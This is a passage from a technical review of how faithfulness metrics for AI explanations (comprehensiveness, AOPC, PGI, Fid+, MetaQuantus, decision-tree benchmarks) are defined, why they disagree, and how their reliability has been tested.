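| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Rationale deleted | Large drop | One comparison |
| Dependence | AOPC | Top-ranked features replaced step by step | Large drop | Mean |
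| Dependence | PGI | Noise on the top-ranked features | Large change in either direction | Mean |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | Everything but the rationale deleted | High score | One comparison |
| Retained support and invariance | Insertion AUC | Top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred image | High score | Weighted mean |
| Retained support and invariance | PGU | Noise on the other features | Little change in either direction | Mean |

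Changing only the number of features deleted can reverse a ranking of explanations. On the three-feature model above, suppose one attribution ranks the features a, b, c and another ranks them c, a, b. If the analyst deletes only the top feature, comprehensiveness is 0 for the first attribution and 0.3 for the second. If the analyst deletes the top two, it is 0.6 for the first and 0.3 for the second. AOPC, which averages over all the steps, is 0.375 for both.

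Metrics can also rank explanations in opposite orders because they measure the change in the model's score differently. Suppose removing one feature lowers the score by 0.2 and removing another raises it by 0.3. Comprehensiveness is higher for the first feature because it measures how far the score drops. A metric that ignores the direction of the change, such as PGI, is higher for the second.

Metrics in the same family can also conflict, even on a model whose features act independently. Infidelity and Faithfulness Correlation are both correspondence metrics, but they ranked the oversized and reversed attributions in opposite orders on the model 3a + 2b + c.

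The functional covers only metrics that test a fixed model on altered inputs. It leaves out ROAR, for instance, which removes features and then retrains the model. The division into components also isn't always unique, because an analyst can sometimes move part of a calculation from the assessment into the aggregation without changing the ranking.

### What the explanation claims

Shanklin and colleagues attribute such conflicts to the incomplete specification of faithfulness, which leaves a rationale open to more than one interpretation. In the three-feature example, the rationale {a} could mean that a is enough to produce most of the score, which is true and is what sufficiency tests, or that the score depends on a, which is false and is what comprehensiveness tests. Both results are correct, so a more precise measurement wouldn't resolve the conflict. The analyst has to decide which interpretation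 is intended.

Attributions are ambiguous in the same way. Their numbers could be meant to predict how the score will change, to rank the features, or only to select the top few.

*BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, argues that no single measure of faithfulness suits every dataset and type of explanation, and proposes two. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Haufe and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) that researchers should formally specify what an explanation is meant to achieve. Researchers would then know what a metric should test before they compute a score.

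Besides incomplete specification, Shanklin and colleagues consider two other possible reasons why the metrics disagree. The metrics might be imperfect indicators of a single agreed quantity, in which case some are faulty and validation should expose them. Or people might disagree about what fidelity is. Shanklin and colleagues accept that all three can coexist, but argue that incomplete specification best explains the differences among the eight metrics.

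It argues that the disagreement isn't measurement error, because each rewriting reproduces its metric exactly and the metrics must therefore define different quantities rather than roughly estimate the same one. This argument is weaker than it looks. A metric that removes the lowest-ranked features and rewards a large drop would also fit the functional perfectly, but it would be wrong under any normal reading of an attribution. Fitting the functional therefore can't show that a metric is sound. The metric also has to test a claim that someone makes with the explanation.

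### Evidence that some metrics are faulty

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) identifies a systematic weakness in explanation metrics for graph neural networks. These models make predictions about graphs (nodes joined by edges), such as molecules. An explanation is usually a subgraph that supposedly mattered to the prediction. A common metric, Fid+, measures how much the prediction changes when the explanation is deleted, much like comprehensiveness.

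Azzolin and colleagues give the example of a one-layer network applied to a chain of nodes. Each layer passes information one step along the edges, so the prediction for the node at the end of the chain can depend only on that node and its neighbour. A good explanation contains only the edge between them, while a bad one contains every edge in the chain. Deleting either explanation cuts the end node off from everything else, so both get the same Fid+ score. A variant called RFid+ deletes edges of the explanation at random, but each edge has the same chance of being deleted regardless of how many edges the explanation includes. They prove that irrelevant edges don't affect either metric.

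Their remedy is to delete a fixed number of edges from the explanation, so that padding the explanation lowers the chance of deleting an edge that matters. They tested this on GSAT, a network that outputs its own explanations, by enlarging the explanation from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%. On a scale where higher is better, RFid+ rose from 18 to 21, while the modified metric fell from 54 to 34.

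Whether insensitivity to padding is a fault in Fid+ arguably depends on what the explanation is meant to show. Azzolin and colleagues want an explanation to contain all the relevant elements and no others, and Fid+ doesn't check for irrelevant ones. But if a subgraph is meant to show only that the prediction depends on something inside it, extra edges don't make it wrong, and Fid+ could just have a different specification.

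*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) includes a case study comparing two explanations of a graph from the BA-2motifs dataset: the gold-standard subgraph and an adversarial subgraph that contains no information about the label. Their Fid+ scores were close. Fid−, which deletes everything outside the explanation, rated the adversarial subgraph better, and so did a score that combines Fid+ and Fid−. The study attributes this to the out-of-distribution graphs that deletion creates. If the network used the gold-standard subgraph, no sensible reading of the explanation justifies this ranking. However, the dataset's design can't guarantee that the network used that subgraph, and the comparison covers a single graph, with a similar result on one from another dataset.

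### Fidelity as a contested concept

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight metrics they rewrote don't reflect a real dispute about what makes an explanation faithful, because all eight are computed from the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. In their example of a real dispute, one side would call an explanation faithful if the model's internal computation uses the features it names, and the other if removing those features lowers the model's score.

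However, this agreement partly results from how they selected the metrics. The functional covers only assessments that use the model through those scores, so it excludes any standard based on internal computation from the start.

Two loan programs might both refuse anyone with missed payments or high debt. The first checks for missed payments and then checks debt only if there are none. The second checks debt first, and checks for missed payments only if the debt isn't high. Their outputs are identical for every application, so every metric in the table gives a particular explanation the same score for both programs. But if an applicant has both problems, the first program refuses her without checking her debt, and the second without checking for missed payments. Someone who thinks fidelity concerns the process that produced the output will want different explanations of the two refusals.

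Tomsett and colleagues also use a definition of fidelity that refers to the model's process. So the dispute about the concept is real, but it can't explain why sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict, since neither metric measures the process.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, surveyed how researchers evaluated faithfulness in language processing. They found that the evaluations relied on three assumptions, which together form the field's unstated definition of faithfulness. They also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be unrealistic.

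Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if it meets two conditions: no change outside it affects the model's output, and every change inside it does. For a broad class of graph neural networks that assign distinct internal representations to distinct inputs, they prove that the only strictly faithful explanation of a whole graph's classification is the entire graph. This holds whatever the network has learned, so the explanation tells the user nothing. Relaxing the standard allows smaller explanations, but then someone has to choose how much failing each condition matters. Including more of the graph tends to help with the first condition and hurt with the second.

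Jacovi and Goldberg themselves called the requirement "vague and incomplete" in a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021). According to Shanklin and colleagues, they proposed that an explanation should be faithful to the causal chain that people attribute to it. This makes the reader's interpretation part of the standard. The same heatmap could then be faithful for an engineer who takes it as a list of places to look and unfaithful for a customer who takes it to show the cause of a decision.

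### How often metrics disagree in practice

A single contrived model is enough to prove that two metrics are not equivalent. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) looked for disagreement between metrics on one synthetic and four public tabular datasets, training a logistic regression model and a three-layer neural network on each. They explained the predictions with Integrated Gradients and two versions of SHAP, each with four baselines, and added random attributions as a control. They repeated each evaluation three times.

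They then ranked the explanations with PGI and two other metrics. The area under the ablation curve (ABC) perturbs features in order of attribution and tracks the model's performance. Bottleneck distance (BND) compares the overall shape of one set of explanations with the shapes of the other sets, without perturbing anything, and gives the best score to the set most similar to the rest.

Barr and colleagues report that the rank correlations "reveal little consensus", but the disagreement over the top three explanations for each dataset came entirely from BND. PGI and ABC had the same top three, in the same order, on all five datasets. BND ranked a different explanation first every time, and only 4 of its 15 top-three selections also appeared in theirs. PGI and ABC did differ lower in the rankings, so they aren't interchangeable.

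BND measures consensus among explanations. As Barr and colleagues acknowledge, it has no built-in definition of a good explanation, and if most of the candidates are poor, it will probably select a poor one. A conflict between BND and a perturbation metric is therefore only weak evidence that perturbation metrics conflict with one another, which makes the result less alarming.

Another of their experiments does suggest a faulty metric. They took the correct explanations of a logistic regression model and shuffled a growing share of them among the inputs, so that more and more inputs had another input's explanation. Scores on any fidelity metric should then get steadily worse. ABC scores did, but BND scores barely changed until more than half of the explanations were misplaced, and PGI scores did not decline steadily. Incomplete specification can't account for this, since a shuffled explanation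 is worse however it is interpreted.

PGI also depended heavily on its settings. On a spam-detection dataset with 57 features, Barr and colleagues varied k, the number of top-ranked features that receive noise, and compared versions of Integrated Gradients with different baselines. The version that used examples of the opposite class ranked first for k up to 11, the version that used a sample of the training data ranked first from 12 to 41, and the version that used the features' median values ranked first after that. With one type of noise, random attributions outranked the median version at a fixed k. Barr and colleagues note that there is no theory for choosing k. Sometimes the use of the explanation determines it, as when a credit denial notice lists a fixed number of reasons.

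Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some networks and graphs, changing which perturbations the metric allows can move the score of the same explanation across the measure's whole range. They conclude that nobody can properly interpret a fidelity score without knowing which perturbations were allowed.

They measured the sufficiency of explanations from three self-explaining networks on artificial graphs, using two schemes. The first replaced the part of the graph outside the explanation with the corresponding part of another graph and also deleted random edges. The second only deleted edges. On graphs like those in training, a network called LECI scored higher than GSAT under the first scheme (81 to 78) but lower under the second (82 to 84), where higher is better. On unfamiliar graphs, a third network, CIGA, fell from first place to second.

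These reversals could easily be noise. The scores varied by 1 to 9 points across five training runs, and the gaps between the networks that swapped places were only 2 or 3 points. Each network also produced its own explanations, so the experiment didn't compare different explanations of the same output, as a test of rank non-equivalence would.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) found a much higher rate of disagreement between two faithfulness metrics that gave yes-or-no verdicts on explanations language models wrote in ordinary prose. On the question-answering dataset ECQA, the verdicts differed in 48.3% of cases, averaged over four models, with a range from 35.8% to 54.2%. Two coin flips would differ in 50%. On average, in 104 of the 150 disagreements per model, the same metric called the explanation faithful and the other didn't, so part of the disagreement comes from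 one metric being stricter. In the other 46, the verdicts were reversed, which a difference in strictness alone can't produce. Prose explanations need different metrics from attributions, so these rates don't apply to PGI or AOPC.

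## Consistency tests that need no known correct explanation

When two metrics rank explanations in opposite orders, the conflict doesn't show which is at fault. Researchers can also test one metric at a time by checking whether its scores hold steady when nothing relevant has changed. Such a test is possible despite the Challenge of Unverifiability, but it can only establish reliability. Tomsett and colleagues compared scores across images, explanation methods and metrics. Hedström and colleagues later built MetaQuantus, which adds noise to the input or the model and records how the scores change.

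### Images as raters

Psychologists face a similar difficulty, because they can't observe a trait such as anxiety directly and compare it with a questionnaire score. They instead check whether the scores are consistent, and Tomsett and colleagues applied the same statistics to fidelity metrics. In the analogy, the network is the person taking a set of tests, each explanation method is a test, the fidelity metric is the marking scheme, and each image is a rater who administers all the tests.

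They admit the analogy is imperfect, but it gives them three properties to measure. Inter-rater reliability is high if the metric ranks the explanation methods in the same order on every image. Inter-method reliability is high if the images that score well with one explanation method also score well with the others. Internal consistency reliability is high if different metrics agree about the heatmaps of a single explanation method.

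Psychologists also give the same test twice and compare the results. Tomsett and colleagues left out this test-retest check because their network and explanation methods give the same output every time. But the same heatmap can still get different scores on two runs if the metric itself uses randomness. One version of their procedure fills removed pixels with random colours, and Faithfulness Correlation draws random subsets of features. A test-retest check would have separated this noise from real differences between images.

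### An edge detector with one of the best scores

Tomsett and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10, where it classified 86% of test images correctly. They explained its outputs with four methods: sensitivity maps, gradient × input (the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value), deep Taylor decomposition (which passes the output score back through the layers) and a fast version of SHAP for neural networks. As a baseline, they added an edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness in the image and doesn't use the network.

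They scored all 10,000 test images with the Faithfulness Estimate and with AOPC. For AOPC, they removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most relevant (a higher score is better) or the least relevant (a lower score is better). One version replaced the removed pixels with the dataset's mean value, and another used random colours. To save computation, they based the Faithfulness Estimate on the same 100 randomly chosen pixels in every image.

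When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient × input had the best average AOPC under mean replacement and SHAP had the best under random colours. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, both replacements gave the same ranking, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition best and gradient × input last. The Faithfulness Estimate averaged close to zero for every method.

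The edge detector's success is evidence against the metric's validity, even without a ground-truth explanation, because a map made without the network can match the network's reasoning only by accident. Tomsett and colleagues attribute the result to the removal procedure. An edge map gives low relevance to large plain areas, such as sky, and painting these over with the mean colour removes little information. Painting over an edge changes its contrast but leaves the outline visible.

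They found another cause in the negative scores that gradient × input and SHAP give to pixels that count against the predicted class. Removing the least relevant pixels first removes these, which can raise the network's output for that class. But the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so its output had almost no room to rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, both methods did beat a random ordering. An auditor who saw only the overall average could have rejected both methods over a result that depends partly on the network's confidence.

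### Agreement between images

To measure inter-rater reliability, Tomsett and colleagues ranked the explanation methods separately on each image and computed Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement between the images' rankings, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than random ones would. Negative values mean systematic disagreement.

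| Metric | Mean replacement, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Mean replacement, without edge detector | Random colours, without edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, 20 removals | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, 100 removals | **0.48** | 0.22 | **0.37** | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first, 20 removals | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
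| AOPC, least relevant first, 100 removals | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Tomsett and colleagues note that researchers often treat alpha values below 0.65 as unreliable, and even the highest result, 0.48, is well below that. Krippendorff himself was slightly stricter, advising against relying on data with an alpha below 0.67, according to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of experts who rated AI safety in mental health.

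These cut-offs are more demanding than they look. If one of two explanation methods beats the other on a share p of a large number of images, alpha equals (2p − 1)², so a method that wins on 90% of images produces an alpha of 0.64 and still fails. An alpha of 0.37 corresponds to winning on about 80% of images, 0.13 to about 68%, and 0.04 to 60%. The conversion is only rough for four methods, but it suggests that the results range from a useful tendency (AOPC with mean replacement and 100 removals) to near chance (the Faithfulness Estimate).

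Including the edge detector usually raises alpha when the most relevant pixels are removed first, because the metric ranks it near the bottom on most images. One easily distinguished method can thus make a metric seem fairly reliable, so someone choosing between SHAP and gradient × input should look at the columns that exclude the edge detector.

A low alpha doesn't prove that a metric is noisy. The cut-offs come from studies in which several people judge the same material, where disagreement usually means someone made a mistake, though in the mental-health study the experts disagreed systematically because they worked from different clinical frameworks. There is even less reason to expect explanation methods to rank the same way on every image. SHAP may be more faithful than gradient × input on one photograph and less faithful on the next, in which case even a perfect metric would have a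 low alpha.

Sampling error probably explains part of the result for the Faithfulness Estimate. If the true correlation between attributions and drops is near zero, an estimate from 100 pixels will typically be off by about 0.1, which could easily reorder methods whose true values are close. Using the same 100 pixels for every method cancels only some of this error.

### A good method and a good explanation

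The alpha results matter most to someone who must rely on a single explanation, because published scores are usually averages for the method as a whole. Tomsett and colleagues note that earlier papers reported these averages without the spread of the scores.

An average over 10,000 images can be very precise and still be of little use for predicting the score on any one image. Suppose two methods' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.20 across images and their averages differ by 0.01. If the scores are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the difference is three and a half times its standard error, which is statistically significant. But the method with the better average would score better on only about 51% of the images, so choosing it to explain a single decision, such as a bank's refusal of a loan, would be hardly better than choosing at random.

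Some metrics can't assess a single explanation. ROAR, for example, measures how much accuracy the retrained network loses over the whole dataset. Tomsett and colleagues left it out for this reason and because retraining takes a lot of computation. A bank could use ROAR to choose an explanation method, but not to check the reasons in a particular letter.

The distinction also affects reporting. If alpha is low, a developer should report the average AOPC along with the share of inputs on which the method beats its rivals, and preferably separate results for different kinds of input. Tomsett and colleagues found that scores on all their metrics varied with the class of the image. A bank might find that its explanations score well for applicants with long credit histories and badly for those with short ones, a difference that an overall average would hide.

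### Agreement between methods and between metrics

To measure inter-method reliability, Tomsett and colleagues ranked the 10,000 images by their scores with each explanation method. They then computed Spearman's rho, the correlation between two rankings, for each pair of methods and averaged the results. A rho of 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Without the edge detector, the average was between 0.47 and 0.67 for AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first, but only 0.13 to 0.18 for the Faithfulness Estimate.

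High values here may not be a good sign. AOPC depends on how quickly the network's output falls, and the output falls faster for some images than for others, whatever the explanation. On the toy model 3a + 2b + c, doubling the weights doubles the AOPC of both the correct order and the reversed one. The Faithfulness Estimate is a correlation, so doubling the weights leaves it unchanged. AOPC's apparent advantage may therefore come partly from differences between images that are unrelated to fidelity.

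To measure internal consistency, they computed rho between pairs of metrics over each method's heatmaps. Every row of the table except the last uses mean replacement, and the AOPC results use 100 removals.

| Pair of metrics | Sensitivity | Gradient × input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate and AOPC, most relevant first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
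| Faithfulness Estimate and AOPC, least relevant first | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| AOPC, most relevant first and least relevant first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, random colours and mean replacement | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the metrics generally don't measure the same quantity. Agreement is only 0.57 to 0.77 even between the two versions of AOPC that differ only in what replaces the removed pixels.

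When the least relevant pixels are removed first, a lower AOPC is better. If the published correlations use the raw scores, this metric should therefore correlate negatively with the other metrics if they agree about fidelity. The 0.77 for SHAP would then mean that heatmaps that do well when the most relevant pixels are removed first tend to do badly when the least relevant are removed first. The slightly negative correlations with the Faithfulness Estimate would mean weak agreement.

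Differences between images could again explain this pattern. Pictures of frogs generally got better AOPC scores than pictures of other classes when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and worse scores when the least relevant were removed first. One would expect this if the network's output on frogs drops quickly whichever pixels are removed.

Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one task, and they present their findings only as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable. *DocXEval* (2026), which compares explanation methods for models that interpret documents, checks agreement between metrics more broadly by correlating their rankings across several datasets, models and settings. Sensitivity-n, which like Faithfulness Correlation compares summed attributions with drops in the output, had moderate correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with other fidelity metrics. Infidelity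 had no correlation with the others, and neither did monotonicity, which checks whether adding features in order of importance steadily raises the output.

### How MetaQuantus works

Tomsett and colleagues compared different images, so they couldn't tell a noisy metric from one that detects real differences in fidelity. MetaQuantus reduces this problem by comparing each image with a slightly altered copy. Hedström and colleagues apply it in three steps.

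The analyst first alters either the input or the model. An alteration is minor if the predicted class stays the same and disruptive if it changes. To alter an image, the analyst adds a random number to each pixel, for example between −0.001 and 0.001 for a minor alteration and between 0 and 1 for a disruptive one. To alter the model, the analyst multiplies every weight by a random factor centred on 1, with a wider spread for a disruptive alteration than for a minor one. The analyst then generates new explanations, scores them with the metric and repeats this several times.

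The analyst then makes two kinds of comparison. The first, intra-consistency, uses the scores themselves. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether the altered scores are systematically higher or lower than the original ones. It returns a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the alteration had no systematic effect. The intra-consistency score is the average p-value for minor alterations and 1 minus the average p-value for disruptive ones.

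Inter-consistency, which concerns order, is the share of cases in which an explanation method keeps its exact rank among the methods after a minor alteration, or in which its score gets worse after a disruptive one. Finally, the analyst averages the two intra-consistency and two inter-consistency scores into a combined score between 0 and 1. Hedström and colleagues treat 1 as optimal.

They applied the procedure to ten metrics, but only two of these, Pixel-Flipping and Faithfulness Correlation, measure fidelity. Readers sometimes assume all ten do. The other eight measure complexity, localisation, robustness (whether explanations stay similar when the input changes slightly) and randomisation (whether explanations change when someone scrambles the model or picks another class), with two metrics for each. None of the ten metrics reached the optimum. The localisation metrics barely react to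 disruption, but this finding has no direct bearing on fidelity.

### The two fidelity metrics on ImageNet

Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics on 206 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using a standard pretrained network and three explanation methods. The two fidelity metrics had the highest and lowest combined scores, which average the results of altering the input and altering the model. Pixel-Flipping scored highest at 0.698, only 0.001 ahead of a randomisation metric, and Faithfulness Correlation scored lowest at 0.480.

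The table breaks these scores down and adds two useless metrics for comparison. One returns the same set of scores whatever the alteration. Hedström and colleagues tested such a metric to check that their procedure would catch it. The other returns new random numbers from the same distribution every time, and its row gives the results that probability theory predicts for three explanation methods.

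| Metric | Scores similar after minor noise | Scores different after disruption | Rank kept after minor noise | Score worse after disruption | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping, input altered | 0.518 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.574 | 0.623 |
| Pixel-Flipping, model altered | 0.515 | 1.000 | 0.719 | 0.863 | **0.774** |
| Faithfulness Correlation, input altered | 0.518 | 0.550 | 0.342 | 0.470 | 0.470 |
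| Faithfulness Correlation, model altered | 0.497 | 0.586 | 0.329 | 0.546 | 0.490 |
| Fixed scores | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Random numbers (expected) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.458 |

Faithfulness Correlation gave an explanation method the same rank before and after adding noise too slight to change the prediction almost exactly a third of the time, which is the rate expected from ranking three methods at random. Its other results were also close to those of random numbers, and a metric that returned fixed scores would have done slightly better overall.

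The ranking result extends beyond ImageNet. On three datasets of smaller images, Hedström and colleagues ranked six explanation methods, so chance would preserve a rank about 17% of the time. Faithfulness Correlation preserved ranks 18% to 20% of the time. Pixel-Flipping preserved them 29% to 33% of the time, which is better than chance but far below the figure of about 70% it reached on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure was higher partly because only three methods were ranked.

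Faithfulness Correlation did respond to disruption on the smaller images, scoring between 0.86 and 0.99 for this, compared with 0.55 and 0.59 on ImageNet. Its output is therefore not purely random. The metric may carry a signal that shows up in averages over many images but is too weak to rank methods on each image, much like the measures Tomsett and colleagues examined.

Hedström and colleagues suggest that the rankings are unstable because fidelity metrics are known to be sensitive to their settings. The random choice of subsets is another plausible cause, since it could reorder similar methods even with no noise added. Scoring the unaltered images twice would show how much of the instability comes from this sampling. If most of it does, an analyst could reduce the instability by drawing more subsets.

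They also tried twelve settings of Faithfulness Correlation on ImageNet, combining three replacement values with four subset sizes. Replacing features with the mean and using subsets of 102 features gave the highest combined score, but the differences were small. Earlier studies had found that such settings strongly affect the results of fidelity metrics. Both findings can hold because two settings can be equally stable and still favour different explanations. Tuning a metric for a high combined score therefore selects for stable settings, which may not measure fidelity any better.

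The same applies to their finding that metrics in the same category get more similar results on the four criteria than metrics in different categories. They contrast this with the low correlations that Tomsett and colleagues reported. But similar results on these criteria mean that two metrics are about equally stable and reactive, not that they give the same explanations high scores.

### What the combined score rewards

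Hedström and colleagues test metrics with disruption as well as noise, because a metric that returns fixed scores is perfectly stable. Such a metric ignores both the model and the explanation, and it scores zero on both disruption criteria. Yet its average across all four criteria is 0.5, within 0.2 of the best metric on ImageNet. Real metrics can behave this way too. When the researchers altered the model on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the Pointing Game scored exactly 1, 0, 1 and 0. It is therefore worth looking at the four criteria separately before comparing combined scores.

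The optimum of 1 is also misleading. If minor noise has no systematic effect on a metric's scores, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its average is about 0.5. An average near 1 requires scores that don't move at all, or whose increases and decreases almost exactly cancel every time. The figures around 0.5 for Pixel-Flipping and Faithfulness Correlation are therefore what a metric with no systematic drift should get, although they look mediocre against an optimum of 1. The realistic maximum of the combined score for such a metric is about 0.875, even with perfect scores on the other criteria.

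A p-value also depends on the number of images, and with enough of them the Wilcoxon test detects shifts too small to matter. The Complexity metric, which measures how widely an attribution spreads over the features, kept every ranking intact under minor input noise on both ImageNet and MNIST. Yet its score for similarity after noise was only 0.170 on ImageNet (206 images) and 0.009 on MNIST (1,024 images). Noise probably spreads the attributions slightly more in nearly every image, which is a tiny but consistent change. The larger samples may also help explain why Faithfulness Correlation seemed more responsive to disruption on the smaller images.

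A more serious problem with the disruption test is that a valid fidelity metric could fail it. Suppose a loan model computes 3a + 2b + c, all three inputs equal 1, and a disruptive change to the weights turns it into −a + 4b + 0.5c. Gradient × input gives (3, 2, 1) before the change and (−1, 4, 0.5) afterwards. Both attributions are correct for the model they explain, so Faithfulness Correlation gives both a perfect score of 1. But MetaQuantus counts a score that stays the same after disruption as a failure, so the metric would get zero on both disruption criteria, as would a metric that returns fixed scores.

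The procedure thus assumes that explanations become less faithful when the input or model is badly disturbed. That may be true of some methods on some networks, but checking it would require the missing ground truth. Hedström and colleagues concede part of this point, writing that the behaviour of explanation methods under disruption is unverifiable and that the expected fall in scores may not always occur in practice.

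A metric can also pass the disruption test for the wrong reason. After the disruption, the analyst still explains the class that the network originally predicted, even though it now predicts another. The network's score for the original class has usually dropped, and the area under a Pixel-Flipping curve depends on that score. The area can therefore change a lot even if the new heatmap is as faithful as the old one. This may partly explain Pixel-Flipping's perfect score of 1.000 for reacting to changes in the model.

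Hedström and colleagues warn that reliability doesn't imply validity, and that users could misinterpret the tests. Their experiments also covered only image classification. The minor-noise results are the most informative part of the study for fidelity, because they rest on the weaker assumption that a tiny change that doesn't affect the prediction usually has little effect on fidelity. A metric whose rankings shift under such a change gives a bank little basis for choosing between two explanation methods.

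### Using the combined score to improve a metric

Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, argue for a modified metric using MetaQuantus, which two of them had also worked on. They start from the problem that a single explanation is hard to judge by its score, because two explanations of different inputs can have the same Pixel-Flipping score even though one is among the best possible for its input and the other is only average.

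The proposed remedy, the Quality Gap Estimate, reverses the attribution's ranking of the features and subtracts the reversed version's score from the original's. On the toy model, the correct order has an AOPC of 3.5 and the reverse has 2.5, so the correct order gets an estimate of 1 and the reverse gets −1. An estimate of zero indicates an average explanation. This takes no more computation than the usual practice of comparing the explanation with a single random one.

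To test whether the gap ranks explanations as the original metric does, they scored all 3,628,800 possible orderings of ten features for each of five inputs from a tabular dataset. The gap ranked 85% of pairs of explanations the same way as Pixel-Flipping did. Subtracting the average score of random explanations instead required more than six random explanations per input to reach the same agreement. The other 15% of pairs changed order, and without ground truth nobody can tell which of the two metrics ranks them correctly.

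On one of two image datasets, Pixel-Flipping had a MetaQuantus score of 0.579 when Eiras-Franco and colleagues subtracted the score of a random explanation, and 0.801 when they subtracted the score of the reversed explanation. Most of the improvement came from the part of MetaQuantus that tests how well a metric reacts to disruption, which rests on the most doubtful assumption.

Another of their results shows why a reaction to disruption can be hard to interpret. Across all orderings of the ten features, Pixel-Flipping scores had an average standard deviation of 0.191 on a trained network but only 0.001 on an untrained one. Removing features barely changed the untrained network's output, so the best and worst explanations scored almost the same. If disruption similarly flattens a network's output, the gap will shrink for every explanation, including a faithful one.

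The remedy did little for Faithfulness Correlation. Its advantage over subtracting a random explanation's score was about 0.01 on ImageNet, compared with more than 0.35 for the Faithfulness Estimate. Eiras-Franco and colleagues attribute this to Faithfulness Correlation's tendency to score the same input very differently from run to run, which a test-retest check would measure directly.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) compares evaluating explanations without a known correct one to judging how well an algorithm has grouped data when nobody knows the right groups. It proposes constructing cases with known explanations as an alternative to meta-evaluation. Tomsett and colleagues had tried something similar in early experiments, using images like those in tests of human visual reasoning. They could obtain the correct heatmaps only for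 very simple models, and the results gave little indication of how the metrics would behave on more complex models and datasets.

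## Tests on models whose reasoning is known

A metric can pass every consistency test and still be wrong in the same way each time. To detect this, researchers need to see how the metric scores an explanation they already know is right. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues get such explanations from decision trees, and call the result the first objective benchmark for fidelity metrics.

### Decision trees on images of shapes

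A decision tree makes a prediction by answering a series of yes-or-no questions, each about a single feature. The first question in a tree for loan decisions might be whether the applicant has missed payments and, if so, the next might be whether her debt is above some threshold. The answers determine a path from the top of the tree to a leaf, which holds the prediction. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues count every feature on the path as important and all others as irrelevant. They set the size of each importance value by impurity, a measure of how mixed the training labels are at a given point in the tree.

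They used two datasets of 52,000 synthetic images each. For each dataset, they trained one tree on 50,000 images and computed the scores on the other 2,000. The images are 128 × 128 pixels and contain circles, squares and crosses. The label is a number that a fixed formula computes from the count of each shape. The background is black in the first dataset and a photographed texture in the second. Metrics often remove pixels by blacking them out, which doesn't change a black background but leaves a conspicuous black patch on a texture. The second dataset therefore produces more out-of-distribution inputs.

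The benchmark applies each metric to the model's real explanation. That explanation is perfectly faithful, so any metric that doesn't give it the best possible score is wrong. The table shows mean scores, with standard deviations across images in brackets.

| Metric | Expected score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.787 (0.296) | 0.298 (0.340) |
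| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.775 (0.289) | 0.487 (0.353) |
| Region Perturbation (AOPC) | 1 | 0.219 (0.181) | 0.233 (0.163) |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 (23.6) | 8.63 × 10⁷ (1.1 × 10¹⁰) |

None of the four metrics came close to its expected score, and they disagreed with one another. On the black backgrounds, Infidelity ranged from a perfect 0 on some images to 481 on another. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that existing metrics are not reliable enough for real use, especially in medicine. They also argue that if a model assigns anything unusual to a catch-all class, such as "no disease found", no explanation of a healthy scan can score well, because the model will still confidently classify the scan as healthy after pixels are removed. The argument is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, since the trees predicted numbers instead of classes.

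Some of the published figures need correcting. The text describes all four metrics as worse and more variable on the textured images. This is true of three, but Region Perturbation rose slightly and its spread fell. The abstract puts the best metric 30% away from a perfect result, but its score of 0.787 is 21% away. The 30% may have come from that score's standard deviation, which is close to 30%. The last standard deviation in the table, for Infidelity on the textured images, can't be right either. With a maximum of 4.78 × 10¹⁰ and a mean of 8.63 × 10⁷, it can't exceed about 2 × 10⁹. A single image accounts for more than a quarter of that mean, so the mean is a poor guide to the typical image. All these figures come from the 2024 preprint; Miró-Nicolau and colleagues published the study in *Information Processing & Management* in 2025.

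### Whether any explanation could have scored perfectly

The conclusion about the metrics depends on the assumption that a correct explanation can get a perfect score. A loan model with a single rule is enough to test this assumption.

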